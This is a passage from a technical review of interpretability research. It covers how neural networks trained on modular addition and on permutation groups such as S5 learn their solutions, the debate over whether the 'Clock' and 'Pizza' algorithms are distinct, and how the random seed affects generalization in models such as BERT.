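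How fast a frequency grows in the first few steps also helps predict whether it remains. Using both initial signal and early growth, a simple classifier predicted which frequencies remained with 83.8% accuracy. This accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many examples of each kind the classifier saw. For example, Ding and colleagues used p = 59 in one experiment, which gives 29 frequencies. If four remain, a classifier that always predicted that a frequency would not remain would be right 86% of the time.

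The two studies are fairly consistent. Both find that a frequency's initial size matters, and the phase mismatch in He and colleagues' equations is a plausible cause of the differences in early growth that Ding and colleagues measured. The mismatch depends on the output weights as well as the embedding, and Ding and colleagues redrew the output weights in every run. That would explain why the initial embedding determines only how likely each frequency is to be learned.

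They disagree more about whether frequencies affect each other. He and colleagues' equations treat each frequency as independent, but only while the weights are small. Ding and colleagues followed the circles during training and found that their growth fits well to linear equations in which each circle's growth depends on the sizes of some others. Some pairs increased each other's growth, while others reduced it. These equations are a fit to the observed curves, so they don't establish how one circle influences another.

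### From modular addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. In modular addition the identity is 0, and the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 4. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another group, called S5, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

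Chughtai and colleagues used groups to test whether the method Nanda and colleagues found was specific to addition. Their explanation relies on representations from group theory. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, a representation can assign to the number a the matrix that rotates a plane by the angle w_k a. When p = 7, rotating by the angle for 3 and then by the angle for 6 is the same as rotating by the angle for 2. Each frequency gives one such representation.

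For S5, each shuffle can become a 5 × 5 matrix that reorders a list of five numbers. This representation splits into smaller ones. A list of five equal numbers stays the same under every shuffle, which gives a one-dimensional part where nothing happens, and the remaining four dimensions form what mathematicians call the standard representation. An irreducible representation is one that doesn't split any further. S5 has seven of them. Leaving out the one where nothing happens, they are:

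| Representation | Dimension |
|---|---|
| Sign | 1 |
| Standard | 4 |
| Standard multiplied by sign | 4 |
| Two others | 5 each |
| One other | 6 |

The sign representation is the simplest. It assigns 1 to a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number.

The character of an element is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of its matrix. For a rotation, this is twice the cosine of the angle. For the standard representation of S5, it is the number of cards the shuffle leaves in place, minus one. The identity leaves all five in place, so it has character 4, while a single swap leaves three in place and has character 2. In every representation, no element has a higher character than the identity.

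The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose uses this fact. For a representation ρ with character χ, it has three steps:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix of the correct answer.
3. Score each possible answer c by multiplying ρ(ab) by the matrix of c's inverse and taking the character of the result, χ(abc⁻¹).

If c is correct, abc⁻¹ is the identity and the score is at its maximum. In S5, the standard representation gives the correct shuffle a score of 4 and a shuffle that is wrong by one swap a score of 2. The sign representation gives them 1 and −1. It can't solve the task by itself, because half of the 120 shuffles get the top score, but it helps to rule out the other half. For modular addition, the score is 2·cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so the method of Nanda and colleagues is a special case of this one.

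The second step is the hardest for a network, because its neurons add up weighted inputs and have no built-in way to multiply them. For the sign representation, four ReLU neurons are enough. If s and t are the signs of the two inputs, then

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, seven neurons did this job, 119 handled the standard representation and two were always off. They explain less completely how the network multiplies the larger matrices, but suggest that it uses a similar trick with more neurons.

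### What stayed the same across seeds

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the shuffles of five and six cards (S5 and S6), and the even shuffles of five cards (A5). For each group, they trained a transformer and a simpler network with one hidden layer, using four seeds for each. They also trained the simpler network on S5 with 50 seeds.

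They concluded that every network used the three-step algorithm. In each combination, a few representations accounted for at least 93% of the variation in the input and output weights, averaged over the four seeds. Removing the parts of the hidden layer that carry ρ(ab) for those representations ruined performance.

The fit is less complete in the hidden layer, where the parts that carry ρ(ab) account for only 8% to 17% of the variation in neuron activations. Most of the rest depends on a or b alone, which the algorithm doesn't use at that stage, and Chughtai and colleagues regard it as a by-product. Removing it from their main S5 network made no difference. But in the networks that learned modular addition, keeping only the ρ(ab) parts raised the average loss considerably, from about 0.0000002 to 0.26 in the transformers that added modulo 118. That is still far better than the loss of about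 4.8 that guessing would give, but something the algorithm doesn't describe was helping these networks.

### What varied, and with what odds

Networks trained on S5 with different seeds learned different representations, and the number they learned also varied. Most of the 50 networks used two, typically sign and standard, and some used more. The main network used sign and standard, so a researcher who studied only that network would have missed the other representations.

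Networks learned the sign and standard representations of S5 most often, the other four-dimensional representation and the two five-dimensional ones less often, and the six-dimensional one never. In addition modulo a prime, every frequency is equivalent, but no relabelling of S5 turns a one-dimensional representation into a four-dimensional one. The task itself can therefore make some representations more likely than others across seeds.

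Networks tend to learn lower-dimensional representations, but not always. Chughtai and colleagues had expected them to learn the simplest representations, with dimension as a rough measure of simplicity. Four dimensions are enough to tell all 120 shuffles apart, so they thought networks would never need more, but five-dimensional representations were common. Networks also learned the standard representation more often than its product with sign, although the two have the same dimension and the product performs better for the same total size of weights. Dimension may also be the wrong measure, since a higher-dimensional representation may achieve a lower loss with smaller weights.

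The order of learning was partly consistent. The networks learned the sign representation first, but they didn't learn the others in strict order of dimension. In one run, performance levelled off after the network learned the standard representation, then improved again when it learned a five-dimensional one. Transformers learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, even though they have more weights.

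Chughtai and colleagues conclude from these results that weak universality holds. The claim can be tested here because mathematicians have a complete list of each group's irreducible representations.

### Arbitrary for the task, but not without a cause

Two of Nanda and colleagues' networks add angles and score the answers in the same way, but a comparison of their neurons or geometry could miss this. The network from seed 1 uses frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and the one from seed 2 uses 40, 44 and 53. Waves with different frequencies have a correlation of zero over a full set of inputs, so a search for matching neurons would find almost nothing. The geometry differs too, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle can be far apart on another. With p = 7, the neighbours of 0 are 1 and 6 on the circle with frequency 1, but 3 and 4 on the circle with frequency 2. Even so, someone who understands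 one network needs only a list of frequencies to describe most of the other.

Missing matches between neurons in language models are therefore compatible with a shared algorithm, though they aren't evidence for one.

The task doesn't determine which frequencies a network learns, but researchers can trace them to causes in the initial weights. Ding and colleagues changed the frequencies by changing those weights before training. Predicting them is harder in an ordinary network, because the initial embedding gives only probabilities and the proof of which frequency wins applies to one neuron under idealised conditions. For groups such as S5, Chughtai and colleagues suggested that it might be possible to predict from the initial weights which representations a network will learn, but they did not test this.

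## Are the different solutions to modular addition different algorithms?

The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained use different frequencies but the same method, which is to add two angles and read off the answer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the Clock and described another, the Pizza, in networks of almost the same design. The two methods would differ more deeply than two frequencies do, because someone who understood a Clock network would be wrong about how a Pizza network reaches its answers. Other researchers have since argued that the two are versions of one algorithm. Both sides have examined some of the same trained networks, and much of their disagreement is about what makes two algorithms the same.

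### Averaging two points

Both methods start with each number a at the angle w_k·a on a circle. The Clock then needs to multiply the coordinates of the two points. The Pizza only needs the point halfway between the two numbers:

midpoint = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2))

The part in brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum a + b. The factor in front depends only on the difference a − b and sets the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. If that factor is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices, which explains the name.

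For example, take p = 7 and k = 1. Both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 equal 2 modulo 7. The midpoint for 1 and 1 is on the circle itself, at 51.4 degrees. The midpoint for 3 and 6 is in the opposite direction, at 231.4 degrees, and only 0.22 from the centre. Doubling either angle gives 102.9 degrees, the position of 2, after we subtract a full turn from the second.

A network can double an angle approximately by using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The trick relies on |cos t| − |sin t| being close to cos 2t. For a midpoint (x, y), the coordinates of the new point are roughly:

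|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

For 3 + 6, the midpoint is (−0.139, −0.174) and the new point is about (−0.035, 0.196), at an angle of 100 degrees. That is close enough to give the right answer, because the nearest wrong answers are more than 50 degrees from the correct one. Trained networks use more neurons and get a better approximation. In a simple network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, one circle used 44 neurons.

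The last step scores each possible answer c. The two methods give:

Clock score = cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness. If two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, and the scores for all answers are close to zero. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely adds modulo 59 and relies mainly on three circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The extra factor for two kinds of pair is:

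| Difference between the two numbers | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.69 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

The circle with frequency 17 gives almost no signal for a pair of inputs that differ by 26, but the other two circles still give the correct answer a useful score. Using several circles therefore compensates for the pairs that any one circle handles poorly. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

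The network had also learned a partner for each of these circles, with double the frequency. Doubling the frequency makes half a turn a full turn, so numbers opposite each other on the main circle are close together on its partner. The partners seem to matter mostly during training. Removing all of them from the finished network lowered its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

### The evidence for two methods

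Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers. The first had ordinary attention, which can multiply a quantity computed from one input number by a quantity computed from the other. In the second, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always received the same weight. Constant attention can only add, so the second network has no easy way to form the products that the Clock needs.

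They isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared its scores with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas differ only by the extra factor, the Clock formula would explain roughly 80% even in a perfect Pizza network, so the 75% doesn't mean that this network is partly a Clock.

Another test, called gradient symmetricity, compares how the score for an answer changes when the point for each of the two numbers moves slightly. A value of 1 means that the two effects always match. They match in a Pizza network because only the sum of the two points matters. In a Clock network, the effect of moving one point depends on the position of the other, so the two effects can differ. The network with constant attention scored 0.99, and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.33.

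The last test, distance irrelevance, uses only the score that a network gives the correct answer. It measures how much that score varies among pairs of numbers with the same difference, relative to how much it varies among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference between the numbers largely determines the score, as we would expect from the Pizza's extra factor. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the other.

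Together these tests are good evidence that the two networks behave differently inside. The tests don't identify every step, and Zhong and colleagues don't claim that they do. They define the Pizza by the extra factor in the output because many different circuits can produce that factor. They prove that any method that combines the two points only by addition, and treats the two numbers alike, gives a result containing the factor cos(w_k(a − b)/2).

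### Attention and width matter more than the seed

The paper's abstract attributes the variety of solutions to small changes in settings and initial weights, so readers could easily conclude that the seed picks the algorithm. The main experiments support a different conclusion. Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers with a mixture of learned and constant attention:

attention used = α · (learned attention) + (1 − α) · (constant attention)

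At a width of 128, networks with a low α learned the Pizza and those with a high α learned the Clock, with a clear boundary between them. When the width also varied, from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher α to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network strengthens its ordinary layers more than its attention. Away from the boundary, a network's design is therefore a fairly good predictor of which algorithm it learns, regardless of the seed.

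The seed still has some influence. At a width of 1,024 with ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues found a network that met their definition of a Pizza "after several tries", so not every run with these settings produced one. They don't report how many tries it took, so it's impossible to estimate the odds.

Networks near the boundary may also mix the two methods, using some circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas. In one network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually faded. Such a smooth transition would be odd if the two algorithms were unrelated, which is a reason to look for something they share.

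### The case for one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us replace one sum with several smaller ones. For example, because 91 = 7 × 13, we can add 54 and 47 modulo 91 by adding their remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. Modulo 7, both remainders are 5, and their sum leaves a remainder of 3. Modulo 13, the remainders are 2 and 8, which add up to 10. The answer is 10, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

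Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, a set of numbers evenly spaced around the clock face. If a neuron's frequency shares a factor with the modulus, the neuron can represent a coset exactly. For example, when the modulus is 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds equally to all eleven numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6.

A prime modulus has no useful cosets, but neurons can still respond to similar sets of numbers. Modulo 67, with the same frequency of 11, moving from 0 to 6 covers 66/67 of a full turn, so a neuron that peaks at 0 responds almost as strongly to 6, slightly less strongly to 12, and so on. McCracken and colleagues call such a sequence an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency gives more weight to one approximate coset of possible answers, and adding up several frequencies singles out the answer that these cosets share.

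They also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it uses m frequencies, chosen at random and equally strong. With a probability of at least ρ, the correct answer then beats every wrong one by more than δm if:

m > (2·ln p − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a probability of one half and δ of about 0.156, this reduces to m > ln p. The threshold is 4.1 for p = 59 and 4.7 for p = 113, and doubling p adds only 0.7. The derivation relies on chance and approximations, so it estimates how many frequencies are enough but doesn't prove that a network must use that many. McCracken and colleagues' measurements agree with the estimate. As they raised the modulus p from single digits into the thousands, the number of frequencies grew roughly in proportion to ln p in every design they tested.

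This supports a shared principle, but it can't be used to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because both add up cosines at several frequencies. The formula also uses the Clock's score, which lacks the Pizza's extra factor, so the margins can be much smaller for a Pizza network. With frequencies 17, 3 and 44 and inputs that differ by 26, for example, the correct answer scores 0.90 instead of the formula's 3.

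Better evidence comes from replacing neurons. McCracken and colleagues fitted each first-layer neuron with a simple formula, a wave in a plus a wave in b, with the same frequency and with phases φ_a and φ_b:

cos(w_k a + φ_a) + cos(w_k b + φ_b)

Networks kept their full accuracy when these formulas replaced their neurons, across a wide range of learning rates and weight penalties, with ten seeds for each combination. In transformers with more than one layer, the formulas for neurons after the first layer often needed an additional wave in a + b. The simple formula held for networks with constant attention and for those with ordinary attention, which is hard to reconcile with a first layer that works in two entirely different ways.

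### The same disc in both kinds of network

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took this further by looking at all the neurons with the same frequency together. Under the simple formula, only two arrangements are likely. Suppose first that φ_a = φ_b in every neuron. Each neuron's input is then

(cos w_k a + cos w_k b)·cos φ − (sin w_k a + sin w_k b)·sin φ

This depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the midpoint. Plotted for all pairs of numbers, the neurons' inputs form a flat disc, as the Pizza algorithm requires. If φ_a and φ_b are unrelated, the neurons keep the positions of the two numbers separate, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. Adding the two positions flattens the torus into the disc.

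The Clock would produce a thin circle instead of either shape, because its intermediate result is always at the same distance from the centre. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of the Clock and the Pizza, and found the same disc in the first layer of both. In each network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of neurons.

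They then trained hundreds of networks of four designs: transformers with ordinary attention, transformers with constant attention, simpler networks that add the two embeddings, and simpler networks that place them side by side. For each neuron, they recorded which pair of numbers activated it most. In the first three designs, these were mostly pairs of equal numbers, as expected for the disc. The two kinds of transformer were several times closer to each other than to the side-by-side networks, which learned the torus.

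Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that this last design, unlike the others, produced correct-answer scores that hardly depended on the difference between the numbers. The torus explains this, because no pair of numbers sits near its centre and gives a weak signal.

For networks with up to three layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues identified the shapes by counting their holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop around a hole, and a torus has two different loops and a hollow inside. They trained each model with 100 random seeds. Networks with either kind of attention mostly had a disc in the first layer and a disc or a circle in later layers. Some of the later discs were probably rings whose hole was too small for the method to detect.

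The released Clock network is the most important evidence here because it leaves no doubt that the two groups were studying different objects. It doesn't fully settle whether the solutions are different algorithms.

The theorem about discs and tori assumes that neurons follow the simple formula, which excludes the Clock by assumption. The case against the Clock therefore depends on how well real neurons fit the formula, and the fit isn't perfect in networks with ordinary attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some of their first-layer neurons also contain a wave in a + b, and they describe attention as a weak version of the multiplication that the Clock needs. Even if such waves account for a small share of the variation, they could have a larger effect on the output.

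Their own measurements also show that the two kinds of transformer differ. When they applied the original paper's tests to their networks, the two kinds differed greatly in average gradient symmetricity, but the results overlapped, so neither test could always tell the two kinds apart. They used different training settings from Zhong and colleagues, with much weaker penalties on large weights, so the overlap may not be the same in the original networks.

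Finally, the two groups looked at different parts of the released Clock network. The network has a disc in its first layer, but Zhong and colleagues found that the scores it gives to correct answers depend little on the difference between the two numbers being added. A complete explanation has to account for both findings. Some of the Clock computation could bypass the neurons, because attention in a one-layer transformer also feeds directly into the output.

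Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, from the same group, write in the abstract of *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that both kinds of transformer contain both patterns, with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like waves in later layers and the output. If so, the Clock and the Pizza partly describe different stages of one calculation.

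### Networks without clean circles

The comparison between the Clock and the Pizza covers only a minority of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Of the one-layer transformers that got every test pair right, 34% met the criterion for circular embeddings. The share was 10% with two layers, 12% with three and 6% with four. The rest had embeddings that looked like lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later work. The runs covered many attention strengths, and some also varied in width, so the seed is only one possible reason for the variety of embeddings.

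The test is also strict. It takes the four directions in which the embeddings vary most, called principal components, and measures how much of each a single cosine wave explains. A network passes if the average is at least 99.5%, so it fails if each component contains a second wave just over 7% as high as the main one. Many of the networks that fail may therefore have nearly circular embeddings.

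McCracken and colleagues say they have explained all the non-circular embeddings. In their account, the odd shapes appear when a plot combines two components with different frequencies. If one coordinate follows a wave with frequency 35 and the other a wave with frequency 8, the points trace a looping pattern called a Lissajous curve. Plotting each component against the other one with the same frequency gives a circle again. They demonstrate this on one network that adds modulo 91.

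This convincingly explains the looping curves, but not why two thirds of the networks failed the test. The test scores each component separately, so a network with clean waves passes no matter how anyone pairs them for a plot. In the networks that failed, at least some components can't be single waves.

A related possibility is that some networks only appear non-circular because the method that finds the components mixes their circles together. This may happen when two circles are about the same size. A component made of equal parts of two waves scores only 50% on the test, even if the network uses two perfect circles. Measuring the strength of each frequency across the whole embedding would show whether this happened. The neuron replacements are also encouraging for the unified account, because they worked for a wide range of networks. But McCracken and colleagues used different training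 settings, so their networks may not include the same odd cases. The unified account probably covers many of the non-circular networks, but the evidence doesn't yet establish that it covers all of them.

### Is the shared description too general?

A description that fits every network may do so because it is very general. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which explores a set of connected points by visiting the nearest ones first. Breadth-first search is the same algorithm whether a programmer writes it with a queue or a linked list. They argue that the Clock and the Pizza are likewise two implementations of one template.

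Some of the template's content follows almost automatically from the neurons being waves. McCracken and colleagues prove that their simple neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that this is true of any neuron that follows a wave. Modulo 67, a neuron that follows a single wave is above zero for 33 of the 67 numbers, which count as an approximate coset. The theorem is therefore a useful way to describe waves, but it makes no new prediction about them.

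McCracken and colleagues also count opposite results as support for their theory. Modulo 66, they found that networks used the frequencies that give exact cosets more often than others, and they take this as strong evidence that networks attempt something like the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Modulo 91, they found no such preference across 100,000 seeds, and they take this as strong evidence that networks do the same thing whether or not exact cosets exist. Each reading is reasonable by itself, but if a preference and the lack of one both support the theory, neither result is much of a test.

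The template does exclude some possibilities, though. It wouldn't fit a network that memorised a table of answers, or one whose neurons responded to arbitrary sets of numbers. The prediction about the number of frequencies can also be tested, and it fails for networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, such as those of He and colleagues. These networks learn all the available frequencies. McCracken and colleagues therefore restrict their prediction to other designs, and they say they don't know why the number drops so sharply when a network has an embedding or a second hidden layer.

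In an appendix, they relate their account to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation: what problem a system solves, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. They place the shared algorithm at the first level. This seems to understate their account, which says more than that the networks solve modular addition, something any accurate network does. But the placement does suggest that two networks can fit the shared account and still use different procedures, as Zhong and colleagues claimed.

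Knowing that both networks combine approximate cosets is enough to recognise a new network as the same general kind, but not to predict its errors. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the constant-attention network got every pair wrong at certain differences between the two numbers, while the accuracy of the network with ordinary attention didn't depend on the difference. Someone who knew the Clock and Pizza formulas could have predicted this contrast.

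### Cosets or matrices in networks that combine shuffles

Researchers also disagree about how networks combine shuffles of five cards (the group S5). Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks turn shuffles into matrices and multiply them. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks trained in the same way and concluded that they use cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues say this refutes the matrix account.

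For shuffles, one coset contains all those that move the first card to third place. There are 25 such cosets, one for each combination of a card and a place, and each contains 24 of the 120 shuffles. Another coset contains all the shuffles made of an even number of swaps, and another contains all those made of an odd number.

The two accounts are closer than they sound. For example, the four neurons that multiply the signs of two shuffles are each active for a different combination of even and odd, such as when the first shuffle is even and the second is odd. We can describe these neurons exactly either as multiplying two 1 × 1 matrices or as detecting which cosets the inputs belong to.

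Something similar is true of the larger standard representation. Its score for a possible answer c is the number of cards that c and the correct shuffle put in the same place, minus one. The number of matching cards equals the number of the 25 cosets that contain both shuffles. A network that checks cosets and a network that multiplies matrices can therefore produce identical scores for every input, so we can distinguish them only by their intermediate steps.

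The matrix account was weakest here, because it left most of the hidden layer's activity unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues' stronger evidence came from the weights and from removing parts of the hidden layer. That evidence is compatible with cosets, since a wave or matrix entry that takes the same value across a coset also carries information about the coset.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations more strictly, by using them to prove how accurate a network must be. Without an explanation, the only way to be sure of a network's accuracy is to run it on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles and check 120 scores for each, or 1,728,000 in total. An explanation can shorten this work. For example, if a network's score for c depended only on how c differed from the correct answer, we could work out all the other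 scores from the 120 for one pair. Real networks follow such rules only approximately, so the proof must allow for the largest possible error. If the explanation leaves out too much, that error is too large for the proof to guarantee any accuracy.

Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee of accuracy from either of the earlier explanations alone. They described further structure in the hidden layer, presented it as a step towards uniting the two explanations, and used it to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for a little under half of their networks. The earlier explanations may still be true, since a true but incomplete explanation would also fail to give a useful guarantee. For the remaining networks, the new explanation may be incomplete too, or some seeds may lead to a different solution. An advantage of this method is that it tests every network separately, so a researcher can't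 rely on a few examples that fit the explanation.

McCracken and colleagues see the coset result as support for their account, because approximate cosets include exact ones. They conjecture that networks trained on any group will use either exact or approximate cosets. Their experiments covered only modular addition, so the evidence for shuffles comes from Stander and colleagues. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (2026), McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues later reported that a multidimensional version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem describes what networks learn on another family of groups. But these groups are closely related to modular addition and less challenging than shuffles, where the order of the inputs matters.

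### When do two computations count as one algorithm?

Comparing algorithms would be easier if each network had exactly one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for networks that compute simple logical functions of true-or-false inputs. The networks were so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation.

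Researchers tried the two main ways of explaining a network, and neither gave a unique answer. In the first, they find a part of the network, called a circuit, that reproduces the network's behaviour, then work out what the circuit does. Several different circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. In the second, they start with a possible algorithm and search the network's activations for something that matches each of its steps. More than one algorithm matched the activations, and the same algorithm could match in more than one place.

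Larger tasks may allow fewer alternative explanations, since an explanation of modular addition with p = 59 has to fit 3,481 pairs of numbers, while an explanation of a logical function of two inputs has to fit only four. But larger networks also have many more places where an explanation could match. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

If one network can have several valid explanations, two research teams could study identical copies and report different algorithms. A Clock explanation of one network and a Pizza explanation of another are therefore weak evidence that the networks differ. Testing both explanations on both networks gives much better evidence. Zhong and colleagues did this with their formulas and measures, as did Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues when they looked for the disc in the released Clock network. Claims that two networks agree need the same caution, because even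 if one explanation fits both, another might fit only one.

The answer also depends on what counts as the same algorithm. If giving the same answers is enough, the Clock and the Pizza are the same. A stricter standard requires the same intermediate results, allowing for a change of coordinates. By that standard they are different, because their intermediate results contain different information. With an odd modulus such as 59, the Pizza's midpoint determines the two inputs, though not their order, while the Clock's point determines only their sum. Doubling the midpoint's angle and ignoring its distance from the centre gives the Clock's point, but the midpoint can't be recovered from the Clock's point.

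So a network could compute the midpoint first and the Clock's point later, and whether we call it a Pizza or a Clock would depend on the layer we examined. The constant-attention network's scores still contain the extra factor, so it never completes the second step. Judging by its scores, the released Clock network comes much closer. On this reading, both sides are partly right, because the networks start in the same way but differ in how completely they remove the effect of the difference between the two numbers.

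Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations may not need to be unique, as long as they let researchers predict and control what a network does. This standard also works for comparing networks. The Clock and the Pizza can count as one algorithm for predicting how many frequencies a new network will use, but they are different algorithms for predicting which sums it will get wrong if part of it is damaged.

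## Does the seed change what a network does on unfamiliar inputs?

In modular addition, different internal solutions rarely lead to different answers, because there are few possible inputs and the networks get nearly all of them right whichever frequencies they use. Language models handle far more inputs than any training set can cover, so two models that agree on familiar text can still disagree elsewhere. The seed usually changes a model's average score very little on tests that resemble the training data, but it can determine whether the model succeeds or fails on inputs that differ in kind from that data, which researchers call out of distribution. Most of the evidence for this comes from small models.

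### One language model, fine-tuned 100 times

The best-known early example comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They further trained (fine-tuned) BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did this 100 times from the same original (pretrained) weights, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

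On new examples from the same dataset, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a harder dataset of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that the second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear there. In the pairs below, the second sentence doesn't follow, and guessing would be right half the time.

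| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% |

The first two rows show a large effect of the seed. In the third row, every run failed, so the cause must be something the runs shared, such as the training data or BERT itself.

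*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the successful and unsuccessful runs lie in separate basins in weight space. Here, a barrier between networks coincides with a difference in their behaviour.

Some variation between runs is noise from the choice of test examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but Jordan estimated that it would be only 0.21 points with an unlimited supply of similar examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation would remain. This noise is a reason to ignore differences of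 about a point between seeds, but it can't explain a range from 0% to 66%.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind. Researchers can't use the training data or an ordinary test to choose between these models, so an arbitrary choice such as the seed determines which one they get.

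Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknown numbers. One is β, the number of people each infected person infects per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible. The other is D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at this rate:

growth rate = β − 1/D

The rate is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data, the starting value they chose for D strongly affected the forecast.

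The same thing can happen with real data and models much simpler than neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each model used different variants to represent the same clusters. The models were about equally accurate on new British patients, but their accuracy varied much more on other patients. Their accuracy rankings on the two groups were only weakly correlated (0.135).

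Unlike a misleading pattern in the training data, underspecification leads some training runs to succeed where others fail. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Using the ink improves accuracy on any test drawn from the same collection of images, so training favors models that use it, and all well-trained models should fail in the same way when it's missing.

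This suggests a practical check, which D'Amour and colleagues applied to several kinds of deep network. They retrained a network with different seeds or other small changes and confirmed that the runs scored about the same on the ordinary test. For example, 50 image classifiers that differed only in seed averaged 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points. They then compared the runs on stress tests, which examine behaviour that ordinary tests miss. They reported evidence of underspecification in every area they examined: image classification, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records. The check can miss cases, because a few dozen seeds produce only some of the possible solutions.

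### Does pretraining settle the outcome?

McCoy and colleagues started all 100 runs from the same pretrained BERT, so their results don't show the effect of the pretraining seed. They guessed that repeating the pretraining would make the results vary even more. Later work found that the pretraining seed affects models after fine-tuning, but didn't isolate the reason.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked for the reason in an artificial world simple enough to measure. It contains 5,175 cities, each with a position on a flat map. The pretraining text consists of seven kinds of statement about the cities, such as dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728, which gives the distance between two of them. No statement gives a city's coordinates, so a model can work out where the cities lie only by combining many statements.

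Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in seed. They then fine-tuned each one on a new task, calculating the angle between the line joining two cities and the line joining two others. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test mixed cities from both groups. A model that had placed all the cities on one map during pretraining should be able to handle the mixed cases, but a model with two poorly aligned maps should not.

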